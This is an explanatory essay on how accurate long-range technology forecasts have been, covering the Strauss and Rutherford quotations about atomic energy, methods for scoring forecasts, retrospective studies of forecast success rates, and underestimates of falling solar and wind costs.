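# How often experts and the public overestimate or underestimate new technologies, and machine intelligence in particular

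## What counts as overestimating or underestimating a technology?

Technology forecasting means predicting what a machine, material or process will do, when it will arrive and how fast people will adopt it. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the modern practice arguably began in 1945 with *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces. Scientists, journalists and company heads had been making forecasts long before that, mostly without any method or anyone checking them afterwards.

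People overestimate a technology when they forecast that it will come sooner or do more than it does, and underestimate it when they forecast that it will come later or do less. People say both that new technologies never live up to the hype and that experts always call the next big thing impossible. Famous quotations illustrate both claims, including a well-documented one about nuclear energy for each.

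### Two quotations about the atom

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Households still pay for electricity, and critics of nuclear power have used the phrase against the industry ever since. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, reports that Strauss told the writers his predictions were personal, since a serious government body "ought not to indulge" in them. Power companies disowned the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill, and the editors of *Electrical World* called it a delusion. Defenders later argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which was then a secret programme, but Wellock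 found nothing in Strauss's papers to support them. The forecast was wrong, but it was one man's, and people who knew the economics of electricity said at the time that they did not believe it.

The stock example of an expert calling a technology impossible is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone hoping for "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" was talking "moonshine", in the wording of *The Times* as reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. The physicist Leo Szilard read the newspaper report on 12 September and, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, thought of the neutron chain reaction that day. Physicists achieved such a reaction in December 1942.

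Rutherford's remark had conditions attached, though. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version in which the verdict holds only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Those means were a new accelerator that fired protons at lithium. Very few protons hit a nucleus, and accelerating all of them took far more energy than the few hits released. The verdict was correct for that machine. The Otago Daily Times' *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933), printed in New Zealand two days after the speech, left out the conditions and reported that experiments had shown the hopes to be moonshine. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford did see a way to nuclear energy and talked it down on purpose to delay a terrible weapon. If so, the public remark was not a forecast. But Jenkin's account is hard to reconcile with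 a private remark that Badash and colleagues record, in which Rutherford reassured a friend that if such a thing were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old.

### Why a list of quotations has no base rate

Badash and colleagues collected four decades of public discussion of atomic energy, which includes nearly every attitude, so a reader could draw from it an accurate list of hype, of dismissals or of correct predictions. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. Around 1903 the press reported that an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the earth. By the First World War, Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, was convinced that people would one day harness atomic energy, and he warned that they had better give up war first. Francis Aston said in 1922 that the hydrogen in a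 pint of water held enough energy to take an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back.

A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found the same habit when studying whether forecasts ten or more years ahead can be trusted. Most of the arguments were "purely anecdotal". Writers cited a few forecasts that looked prescient to argue that such forecasting was feasible, or a few that had failed badly to argue that it was hopeless.

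Both kinds of writer lack a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. A book of famous blunders has no reference class, because its editor chose the entries for being blunders. Suppose that one expert verdict in ten turns out badly wrong, and that a striking failure is fifty times as likely as a sound verdict to get into the book. Failures will then make up about 85 per cent of the entries. If half of all verdicts were badly wrong, failures would make up 98 per cent. Experts are wrong five times as often in the second case, but a reader could hardly tell this from the book.

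The remedy is to fix the reference class before looking at the outcomes, such as every forecast in a given survey or every dated prediction in certain journals over certain years. People can still disagree about which class a forecast belongs to. Strauss's sentence fits equally well among statements by heads of government agencies and among forecasts of the cost of electricity, and there is no reason to expect the two classes to have the same base rate.

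### One forecast, several errors

The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting includes invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, among other things. To score forecasts, it helps to separate five things: when a technology first works, how well it performs, what it costs, how many people use it, and how it affects society. The first two concern capability, or what the technology can do in a test, and the last two concern adoption. A forecaster can be right about capability and badly wrong about adoption, or the reverse.

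Early forecasts for the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet went wrong in this way. According to the National Research Council, forecasters did not foresee the market because they did not imagine that prices would fall while each new user made the network more valuable to the others. Xerox had built a working graphical interface with a mouse, so its managers did not doubt that the technology was feasible, but they did not foresee how it would combine with personal computing to change their own business.

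A single forecast can also underestimate a technology in one respect and overestimate it in another. Suppose a physicist had predicted in 1933 that the first chain reaction would run in 1960 and would soon make electricity free. The reaction ran in 1942, so the physicist would have been eighteen years too pessimistic about the date and far too optimistic about the cost. Real physicists were too pessimistic about timing even after the discovery of fission. Badash and colleagues write that in 1939 physicists thought that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. Strauss was too optimistic about cost. The direction of the error can also depend on the time horizon, as in Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

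Strauss's sentence contained several predictions, though only the one about electricity too cheap to meter became famous. He also predicted that great regional famines would be history, that people would travel fast and with little danger, and that they would live far longer. Air travel did become much safer and people do live longer, though perhaps not "far" longer.

### Hit rate, signed error and calibration

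The most common score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that a judge finds to have come true, usually by a stated date. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated a technology. The signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, shows this. In forecasts of performance or sales, a positive error is an overestimate. The sign is reversed for dates, so if a technology forecast for 2010 arrives in 2015, the error of minus five years is an overestimate because the forecaster expected the technology too soon.

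Suppose that in 1990 a forecaster predicts that ten technologies will each go on sale in 2010. A judge counts a prediction as a hit if the technology goes on sale within two years of 2010. Four go on sale in 2010, and the predictions for the other six are off by 5, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 15 years. The table compares the results when those six are late, early, or a mix of both.

| The six misses | Hits within two years of 2010 | Hits "by 2010" | Average signed error |
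|---|---|---|---|
| All late: 2015, 2016, 2018, 2020, 2022, 2025 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −5.6 years |
| All early: 2005, 2004, 2002, 2000, 1998, 1995 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | +5.6 years |
| Mixed: 2015, 2018, 2025 and 2004, 2000, 1998 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 |

The hit rate is 40 per cent in every row, whether the forecaster was much too hopeful, much too cautious or had no lean either way. The "by 2010" column is more misleading because it counts early arrivals as successes, which gives the cautious forecaster a perfect score despite underestimating six technologies out of ten. The average signed error can mislead too. In the last row large errors cancel to zero, which would look like perfect foresight to anyone who did not also check the size of the errors.

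None of these scores accounts for how confident the forecaster was. Calibration does, by comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happen. Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster who is right half the time should be judged very differently if their stated confidence was 50 per cent than if it was 90. The Brier score measures this difference by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. With five hits in ten, a forecaster who said 50 per cent each time averages 0.25, and one who said 90 per cent averages 0.41. Most old technology forecasts were made without probabilities, or with words like "possibly".

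Good calibration or a high hit rate doesn't by itself show skill, since anyone can be well calibrated about coin tosses or be right often by predicting the obvious. A fair test therefore compares the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as random guessing or trend extrapolation (continuing a measured past trend). Open Philanthropy found that this comparison was impossible for most historical forecasts.

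### What bends the record

Even a complete collection of forecasts can mislead if someone scores it too soon. If the ten technologies with the late arrivals are scored at the end of 2016, only the six already on sale count, and their average error is under two years. The true average is 5.6 years, but the early calculation leaves out the worst overestimates because those products do not exist yet. Scoring early can also make the hit rate too high, because a forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true on any day before then but can fail only when 2040 is over.

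The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for political and economic forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Open Philanthropy notes that when his book came out in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. People often cite the results as evidence on long-range forecasting, though "long-term" in the book usually meant three to five years. Tetlock and colleagues published further results in 2023.

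"Never" claims are the extreme case. A uniqueness claim, the claim that humans have some ability that machines, animals or both lack, typically has no deadline. One clear counterexample refutes it, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. A tally of the settled ones will therefore contain only failures, however good the people who made them were.

Other technologies never enter the count, because nobody forecast them. Fission is a partial example. Eminent scientists had argued about atomic energy for forty years, but Badash and colleagues found that the discovery of fission, and the quick recognition that it might release that energy, still came as a shock. Failing to foresee a technology at all is about as complete an underestimate as possible, but it leaves no forecast to score, so collections of scored forecasts lean towards showing overestimates. A researcher can instead start with important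 inventions and look for people who foresaw them, but this leaves out everything that people expected and never got.

Vague wording also makes some forecasts hard to score. Open Philanthropy gives a forecast from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. A forecast from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be checked in this way, because nobody said how accurate "reliable" was. Another from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, that could have come true in quite different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Judges choose a meaning already knowing what happened, and a generous judge and a strict one can get very different hit rates from the same forecasts.

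Even an exactly worded forecast can be hard to score. People who later checked a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000 found two sources, but these did not settle the number for that year. Where precision is impractical, forecasters can at least name the judge beforehand. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018, and appointed two people to decide, with three physicists to break a tie.

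### What makes a technology transformative

Vague wording is a particular problem for the largest claims, since "transformative" can mean almost anything. The writer Nate Silver has proposed a Technological Richter Scale, and Zvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes the original definition. The scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, on which Silver takes each whole step to mean ten times the power and a tenth of the frequency. It starts with a half-formed thought in the shower, and at level 4 somebody pays for the invention. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adapted levels 5 to 10 for a question to a panel of AI experts. The panel answered it in 2025 and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), again in the spring of 2026.

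| Level | Technology of the … | Effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | month | Sells well and matters in its own category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | year | Upsets its field, with some effects beyond it | The video recorder |
| 7 | decade | Measurably changes daily life | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | Disrupts society broadly | Electricity, the car |
| 9 | millennium | Changes the course of human history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
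| 10 | epoch | Changes the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

The levels measure a technology's effect on society, so a machine with astonishing abilities would score low if nobody used it. Level 8 is the lowest level at which the disruption reaches society as a whole, which makes it a natural minimum for "transformative", but usage varies. Zvi reserves "transformational" for something well above level 8, so an AI as important as electricity would not qualify. Two people can expect the same future and still disagree about whether to call it transformative, so it is more useful to give the level.

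The placings are also open to dispute. Silver put the blockchain at level 7, above the microwave oven. Zvi objected and ran a reader poll that went heavily against that placing. Silver also put nuclear weapons at level 9, largely because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, which mixes what a technology has done with what it might do. The labels are loose too, since three "technologies of the century" (electricity, the car and the internet) arrived within about 150 years of one another. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that they would never score the answers, because the question is inherently subjective. Repeating the question can show whether expectations are rising or falling, but not how often they turn out to be right.

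## How often have long-range technology forecasts come true?

Several researchers have checked large sets of old technology forecasts against what happened. They report success rates from about 10 per cent to almost 90 per cent. Part of that spread comes from who made the forecasts and what they were about, but much of it comes from how the researchers scored them. For example, one set of Japanese forecasts has a success rate of 10 per cent if only full successes count and 68 per cent if partial successes count too.

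### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The book drew on five years of work at Kahn's think tank, the Hudson Institute. Richard Albright later had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that they judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts correct.

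The judges gave the highest marks to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, the use of computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and lasers. They gave the lowest marks to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles.

Albright's pass mark was strict enough that an item could fail even if most judges thought it had come true. Each judge graded items on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet" and 5 "What?", and an item passed if its average was 2 or lower. If five judges said "Okay" and three said "Not Yet", the average would be 2.4 and the item would fail. The judges also differed greatly over how many of the innovations had arrived. They disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

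*The Year 2000* is unusual in giving some idea of how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their main list. They added a second list of 25 less likely developments, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent, which implies that they gave everything on the main list a probability above 83 per cent. Elsewhere in the book, they said they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but that is hard to reconcile with calling the developments on the main list "very likely". On Muehlhauser's reading, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

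### Forecasts with a date to meet

Albright's judges only had to decide whether a predicted event had happened by about the end of the century. The American consultancy Bryce Space and Technology used a stricter test in a study for the US Defense Department, which Fye and colleagues published in 2013. The study covered about 300 technology forecasts, each with a predicted year. A forecast succeeded only if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38 to 39 per cent of the forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of the longer-range ones.

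Open Philanthropy then commissioned the same firm to examine forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects including technology, population and the economy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation. The analysts could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, with 47 of 128 (37 per cent) succeeding.

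This is far better than the 14 per cent in the earlier study. The success rate also did not fall with distance. It was 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts and 36 per cent for those of more than 20 years. But the 30 per cent rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast counts as correct within a seven-year window and a thirty-year forecast within a nineteen-year window, so similar success rates mean that the longer forecasts were less precise.

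The average could also easily have been much higher or lower if the researcher had picked different documents. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts came true, compared with 2 of 10 in the UN's *Agriculture: Toward 2000*. Mullins also scored 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, some of them about population and the labour force, and 12 came true.

To provide a baseline for judging these results, Mullins calculated how often a blind guess would succeed. He assumed that the guess has a random horizon of between 1 and 36 years and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A fifteen-year forecast counts as correct if the event falls within a ten-year window, so a guess has a 10 in 59 chance of success, or 17 per cent. The average across all horizons is 21 per cent.

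Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beat guessing. The figures don't support this for expert opinion, which succeeded 17 per cent of the time after the analysts removed some extreme cases. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and Mullins took the absence of that result as proof that the method was better.

Open Philanthropy's own researcher was not convinced by the 21 per cent figure, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The calculation assumes that every forecast event happens at some point in the 59 years. Only 236 of the 423 events in the statistical sample had happened, so someone guessing would have done worse than 21 per cent. The calculation also gives the same odds to a forecast of a new weapon as to a forecast of city populations, which anyone could make by extending a line on a graph.

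The same problem affects the comparison of forecasting methods. Forecasts that continued a measured trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 per cent before extreme cases were removed. But half the trend forecasts came from a single UN projection of urban and rural population, and nearly all the expert ones came from a 1964 RAND study that covered vaccines, weapons and automation. Trend extrapolation may well be the better method, but these figures don't separate the effect of the method from that of the subject.

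### Partial credit

Kott and Perconti got a much higher figure, 76 per cent, from forecasts of what military technology would exist by 2020. They took 81 statements about ground warfare from works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a policy scholar, the findings of an Army project and a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army then judged whether the technologies existed.

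Kott and Perconti tested whether a capability existed, whether or not anyone had adopted it. A weapon counted if a complete system had passed its tests, if someone was selling it, or if any country was using it, even experimentally. They reasonably preferred this standard because armies often put off buying a new weapon until they need it, but it makes the forecasts easier to fulfil than forecasts of widespread use. Judges could also give partial credit to a forecast that was partly right. However, Kott and Perconti made the forecasts harder to fulfil by removing the forecasters' qualifications, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became a flat statement that the technology would be available.

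The 76 per cent is the average mark, and the share of correct forecasts depends on the mark required to count as correct. By the paper's figures, 59 of the 81 statements (73 per cent) earned more than half a mark and 66 (81 per cent) earned at least half. The paper also counts 72 statements (89 per cent) as correct in the sense that they pointed to research that was still active and making progress. That is too generous, because governments can fund research for decades without getting a usable weapon. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) nevertheless sums up the accuracy as "76% or better". Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director when they did the original study, so they had a professional interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

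Partial successes matter even more in the largest collection of forecasts, which comes from Japan. Roughly every five years since 1971, a public body there has asked experts when each of several hundred developments will happen. In these Delphi surveys, the experts answer once, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The midpoint of the final answers becomes the forecast.

In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that expert panels reviewed the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys and judged that about 70 per cent had come true fully or in part. The panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones because the actual year was often hard to determine, so a development forecast for 1980 that arrived in 2005 would count as a success.

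The share of forecasts that had fully come true was much smaller. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by a Japanese institute for "future engineering", reports this share 20 years after each of five surveys. It fell with each survey, from 28 per cent for the 1971 survey to 10 per cent for the 1992 survey. When forecasts that had partly come true are included, the five rates are 64, 84, 71, 71 and 68 per cent, with no steady decline.

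The topics in the Japanese surveys changed over time, so the experts did not necessarily get worse at forecasting. They expected about a quarter of the topics in the first survey to be realised fairly soon, compared with under 2 per cent in the fifth, so fewer of the later topics had much extra time to come true before they were assessed. The later surveys also included more topics about the spread of a technology through society, which are hard to judge, and the panels often rated them "partly realised".

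A follow-up, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s. Its assessors searched press releases and news reports, referred unclear cases to a network of experts, and left the final decision to specialists with experience of such surveys. About 70 per cent of the topics had again come true at least in part. The total included 147 topics from the 1992 survey that an earlier panel had already marked as unrealised, which will have lowered the rate. But the assessors could also count a topic with an unclear definition as "partly" realised if they thought it had come true to some extent.

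Kott and Perconti also cite a much smaller set of forecasts from 1981, in which researchers put forward 18 scenarios for mental health care over the next 30 years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72 per cent. That is close to the military result, but someone tossing a coin for each scenario would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty.

| Forecasts | Number scored | Horizon | Judges | Test of success | Success rate |
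|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations, 1967 | 100 | 33 years | Eight experts | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts in Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 10 years; 11 years or more | Consultancy's analysts | Date within 30% of the horizon | 38–39%; 14% |
| Mixed forecasts in Mullins, 1964–2000 | 435 | 10 years or more | Same consultancy | Date within 30% of the horizon | 35% (technology 37%) |
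| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | 20–30 years | Ten US Army scientists | Tested, on sale or in use; part marks allowed | Average mark 0.76 |
| Mental health care, 1981 | 18 | 30 years | Researchers | Happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
| Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | 4,320 | Scored after 20 years | Expert panels | Fully realised; fully or partly | 10–28%; 64–84% |
| Japanese surveys of the 1990s | 1,596 | About 20 years or more | Analysts, then experts | Fully or partly realised | About 70% |

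Individual futurists' predictions are rarely scored. In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov for predictions he had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no study that had counted his hits and misses. They also declined to rank the forecasters in their own collection, because a novelist is trying to entertain and a policy scholar may have attached long discussions of uncertainty that the scoring ignored. One project, TechCast, does check its forecasts regularly. It predicts when 30 per cent of potential users in industrial countries will have adopted a technology, and its organiser reports typical errors of one to three years on ten-year forecasts.

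### Computing and everything else

Forecasts about computing and communications were more accurate than others in three of these collections. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of them were correct, while no other field exceeded about half. Kott and Perconti found an average mark of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Sensors had the highest mark, 0.95, and weapons that fire at a visible target had the lowest, 0.50. In the Japanese surveys, information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy had low success rates even when partial successes were counted.

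Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its trends were already visible in 1967. Machines were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, so a forecaster could project these trends and consider how people would use the machines that resulted. In the Japanese record, technical difficulty was the most common obstacle overall, but cost was a major one in energy, transport and construction, where forecasters could not rely on a similar fall in prices.

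In information technology, by contrast, forecasts often failed because a different technology came along first. In 1992, experts expected a worldwide network of digital telephone lines, called ISDN, by 2004, but it never reached that scale because other technology overtook it. The experts did much better when they described a service without specifying how it would work. In 1971, for example, they foresaw a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels, and direct access to databanks overseas. Every survey that Yokoo describes included services like those the internet now provides, though none used the word "internet" for them.

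Some of the advantage may also come from easier questions. "Pervasive business use of computers" is an easier forecast to meet than hibernation for months, because many different outcomes would count. Some information technology forecasts also failed, such as the 1992 survey's forecast that by 2009 better checking methods would let programmers write large software quickly and without errors.

### Which way the forecasts missed

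Mullins found that long-range forecasts were equally likely to put an event too early or too late. On average, events happened about a year sooner than predicted, so the forecasts slightly underestimated the pace of change. But these results cover only the 236 predicted events that had happened.

The RAND study shows how much difference that makes. Among the expert forecasts, nearly all of them from that study, 19 events happened, on average six years earlier than predicted, and another 39 had not happened more than half a century after most of the forecasts. Counting only the events that happened would suggest that the experts were too cautious, even though they overestimated the other 39 by expecting them at all.

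Not every event counted as early really came sooner than forecasters expected. One RAND forecast was for a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the analysts found that the bazooka had fitted that description since 1942. They suspected that they had misunderstood what the forecasters meant. Mullins removed twelve extreme errors before the statistical tests, and in nine of them the event had come at least 27 years before the predicted date.

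Scored collections tend to miss underestimates, and almost any error in Kahn and Wiener's list had to be an overestimate. None of the forecasts in Mullins's collection predicted that something would not happen, but a few in the military collection did. One forecaster wrote that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on vehicles or aircraft, while others in the same collection predicted both for aircraft. With so few negative forecasts, these studies mostly can't be used to test the popular complaint that experts call new technologies impossible.

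Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap in their own study. They did not look for military technologies that no one had forecast. They consider missing a technology just as serious as making a false prediction, since an enemy might have the weapon first.

The Japanese surveys do contain a clear underestimate. In the sixth survey, just before the February 1997 announcement that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult's body cell, experts predicted that cloning livestock from such cells would become possible in 2015. Yokoo blames the method, since the midpoint of the answers hides the few people who may have seen a breakthrough coming. The experts overestimated progress on a treatment to stop cancers from spreading. They usually placed it 15 to 20 years ahead and postponed it in each new survey. In the ninth, in 2009, they predicted general clinical use in 2032.

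### How much the scored forecasts can prove

Muehlhauser, who wrote the assessment of Kahn and Wiener, later reviewed the whole literature for Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from it. He objected to the vague wording, the missing probabilities and the lack of a simple forecast for comparison, and he added that the forecasters had little reason to be accurate. Most exercises had no plan to check the results, and those that did have one did not always use scoring that rewarded people for stating the probability they believed. The Japanese surveys are a partial exception, because the organisers have reviewed old forecasts since the fifth survey. People who answered the earlier surveys had no precedent to suggest that their forecasts would be checked.

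He also pointed out that almost none of the studies can show why some forecasts did better. To learn whether a method works, a researcher would have to assign forecasters to different methods at random and give them the same questions. The trend and expert forecasts in Mullins's collection are far from meeting those conditions. It is also unclear how far the old results apply to forecasters today, who can start from known base rates and practise matching their confidence to how often they are right.

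These objections rule out any single figure for how often technology forecasts come true. Changing the documents, the rule about dates or the treatment of partial successes can change the success rate by tens of percentage points. The objections matter less for comparisons within one study, where the same judges applied the same rules to every forecast. A generous panel, for example, would have raised the marks for weapons as well as for sensors. Computing forecasts therefore do seem to have come true more often than others, and they did so under three quite different scoring methods. This doesn't show that computing forecasters were more skilful, because nobody knows how well a simple trend line would have done on the same questions.

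The finding that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident also holds, provided that Muehlhauser has read their betting odds correctly. For their list to contain even 83 successes, Albright's judges must have wrongly failed 38 of the 55 items they rejected. The strict pass mark could explain some of the gap, but surely not all of it. This evidence comes from only one book, though, and the other collections give no probabilities against which to test their authors' confidence.

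The evidence on dated forecasts is weaker, but most of them did fail. In Mullins's study, nearly two-thirds did. Forecasts that named a single year had at least seven years in which to come true. The analysts needed moderate or heavy interpretation to judge 41 per cent of the forecasts and relied on a single source for 15 per cent, so the exact rate could easily be off by several points. But most of the forecasts could have succeeded only if the analysts wrongly judged at least 66 of them to be failures and made no mistakes in the forecasters' favour.

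## Which technologies were overestimated, and which underestimated?

Most of the forecasts in those collections could only be right or wrong. Forecasts of costs and quantities can also be too high or too low by a measurable amount. Energy agencies have published such forecasts for half a century, and they have badly underestimated solar power and, for most of that time, badly overestimated nuclear power.

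### What energy would cost

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts from up to ten years earlier against actual costs in 2019 for six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water. For each technology, the study used surveys in which experts gave probabilities for a range of possible costs, and the predictions that four simple models would have made from earlier data. Some of these models assume that costs fall by a steady percentage each year (Moore's law), and the others that they do so each time total production doubles (Wright's law).

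For five of the six technologies, the middle forecast of the 2019 cost was too high, which means the forecasts underestimated the technology. The exception was very probably nuclear power, which became more expensive. The models did better than the experts overall, and their ranges contained the real cost much more often. Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a well-calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain the real cost 90% of the time.

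Five misses out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, points out in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the technologies are correlated and that the study covers one particular period. New policies and market forces across the whole energy sector probably pushed down several costs at once, so the five misses are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. Another researcher, Elena Verdolini, says in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* that it remains to be seen whether costs will keep falling faster than forecast.

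Wind experts underestimated by a particularly wide margin how far costs would fall. In a 2015 survey, they gave a low-cost scenario that they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of proving too high. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2014 and 2019 the cost of onshore wind energy fell by 28 to 36 per cent and that of offshore wind by 28 to 49 per cent, both further than in the typical expert's low-cost scenario. The more optimistic experts were more accurate. Cheaper steel and lower interest rates explain only a little of the forecasting error. Turbine size increased faster than the experts expected, and they may also have underestimated how far competitive auctions would force prices down. Extending the past trend for onshore wind would have been no more accurate, because costs fell two to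 four times as much per doubling of capacity as they had over the long run.

Solar experts were too cautious as well. In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), Curtright, Morgan and Keith surveyed 18 of them, and only seven thought it more likely than not that any kind of solar panel would cost as little as $0.30 per watt by 2030. The researchers concluded that solar might struggle to compete as a source of bulk electricity for the next 40 years and advised governments to be careful about large subsidies. By 2022 panels cost about $0.25 per watt, according to *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024).

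### Solar power

Forecasts of solar installations were even less accurate. In 2006 the US Energy Information Administration forecast that the country would have about 0.8 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2016. The real figure was 46 times as high, according to Inside Climate News' *Solar Energy Boom Sets New Records, Shattering Expectations*. Energy Bulletin reports that in 2000 the International Energy Agency (IEA) predicted the world would have 18 gigawatts by 2020. In 2020 alone the world installed about 135 gigawatts, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

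The IEA repeated the error even when forecasting only a year or two ahead. After the world added a record 153 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2015, the agency forecast additions of 148, 134 and 131 gigawatts over the next three years. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?* shows that it had made similar forecasts of flat growth before, while actual growth kept rising. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that in 2021 the IEA raised its forecast of that year's wind and solar growth to nearly 40 per cent above its forecast from a year earlier. That time, the agency had overestimated the damage the pandemic would do.

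The International Energy Agency's projections for solar were far too low even though its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland. They examined every edition of the agency's main annual outlook from 1993 to 2022 and reported their findings in pv magazine.

The IEA has defended its caution by pointing to government policy. The combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 gigawatts of new solar a year, and a scenario with stronger action on climate change required about 120. This defence is reasonable for a projection of current policies, which isn't wrong just because governments later change them, but it doesn't explain why the climate scenario was also too low. China alone installed 383 gigawatts in 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global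 Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Commercial forecasters also guessed too low, though they didn't have to base their forecasts on stated policy. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected world installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024. The LUT researchers put the 2024 figure at 593 gigawatts.

After years of underestimating the growth of solar power, forecasters overestimated it in 2026. The research firm BloombergNEF still expected 649 gigawatts of new solar in August, but cut its forecast to 556 at the end of November, the third reduction of the year. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects 547 gigawatts, down from 634 in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. The main reason is that China now makes solar producers sell their power on the open market, at much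 lower prices. Both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027, but the IEA forecasts 632 gigawatts for 2030, almost the same as in 2025, so the plateau it wrongly predicted for years could now be happening.

People who assume that solar will keep growing at its old rate can overestimate it badly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculates that solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy in 2027 if it kept growing by 42.5 per cent a year, as it had for three decades. The paper offers this only as an illustration. The world had 2,393 gigawatts of solar at the end of 2025, according to *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026). In the IEA scenario that the LUT researchers discuss, supplying 18 per cent of the world's energy takes about 15,500 gigawatts. Solar therefore has no chance of reaching 20 per cent by 2027.

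### Nuclear power and fusion

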